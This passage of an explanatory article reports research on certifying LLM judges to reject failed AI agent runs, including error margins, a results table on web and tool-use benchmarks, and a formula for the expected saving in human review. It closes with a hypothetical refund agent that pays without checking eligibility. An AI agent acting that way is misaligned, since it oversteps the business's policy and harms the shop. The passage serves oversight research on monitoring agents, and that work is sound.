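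Labelling runs from new tasks is more useful than labelling more runs of the same tasks, because a judge's errors within a task can be correlated. Suppose a company labels 100 runs and finds that the judge is right on 80. If the runs come from 100 different tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If they come from 10 tasks with 10 runs each, and the judge's errors within a task have a correlation of 0.5, the sample gives only as much information as about 18 independent runs, and the margin is about 18 points.

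Ignoring the correlation can produce a false guarantee. On one set of simple web tasks, the standard method allowed the judge to reject 98% of runs with a limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues redrew the tasks, the error exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time instead of the promised 5%. (The 98% is also less impressive than it sounds. Only 16% of these runs had succeeded, so rejecting every run without reading any would have stayed within the limit on this sample.)

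The table shows the share of runs each judge could reject with a 10% limit under the corrected method. The web runs are from Lù and colleagues' collection, and the tool-use runs are from τ²-bench.

| Judge | Web runs | Tool-use runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (4 billion parameters), untrained | 51.0% | 0% |
| The same model, trained as a judge | 58.5% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 0% |
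| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 0% |
| A judge that rejected exactly the failed runs | 74% | 52% |

If reviewing a run takes six minutes, the trained model would save about 59 hours of reviewing per thousand web runs and 30 hours per thousand tool-use runs. On tasks that Gan and colleagues set aside for testing, at most 3.7% of the rejected web runs and 1.2% of the rejected tool-use runs were successes.

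The number of labels needed depends on the judge. Training used 914 labelled web runs and 2,600 tool-use runs. The untrained model needed labels only to set the cut-off, and about 175 were enough to hand over half the reviewing of the web runs. On the tool-use runs, the same approach gained nothing. The labels there also appear to come from the benchmark's own scoring program, so the guarantee would cover agreement with that program, including any mistakes it makes.

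A developer can estimate the gain before training a judge. Across seven datasets, the best share a judge could reject was close to this formula:

share = 1.08 × failure rate × (2 × AUROC − 1) − 0.05

The formula uses the untrained model's AUROC, which a few hundred labelled runs are enough to estimate. For the web runs, the failure rate was 0.74 and the AUROC was 0.897, so the formula gives 0.585. The formula is a rough guide because it is based on only seven datasets.

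The method can't make up for a judge that lacks the evidence it needs. In one set of programming tasks, hidden tests determined whether the agent had succeeded, but the trajectory never included their results. The untrained model's AUROC was 0.531, barely above guessing, and no judge could reject any runs within the limit. Adjusting a judge's scores to make them better probabilities doesn't help, because the cut-off depends only on how the judge ranks the runs.

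The guarantee is also approximate. In simulations it held with as few as 20 tasks, but Gan and colleagues have no proof for small samples. It applies to new tasks similar to the labelled ones, so a company that changes its agent or its refund policy would need new labels.

Nearly all of the saving in human review comes from rejecting failures, because Gan and colleagues could rarely certify a judge to approve runs at a useful error limit. A shop using this method could skip human review of many obviously failed refunds, but people would still have to read most of the refunds that look successful, including any in which the agent paid without checking eligibility.
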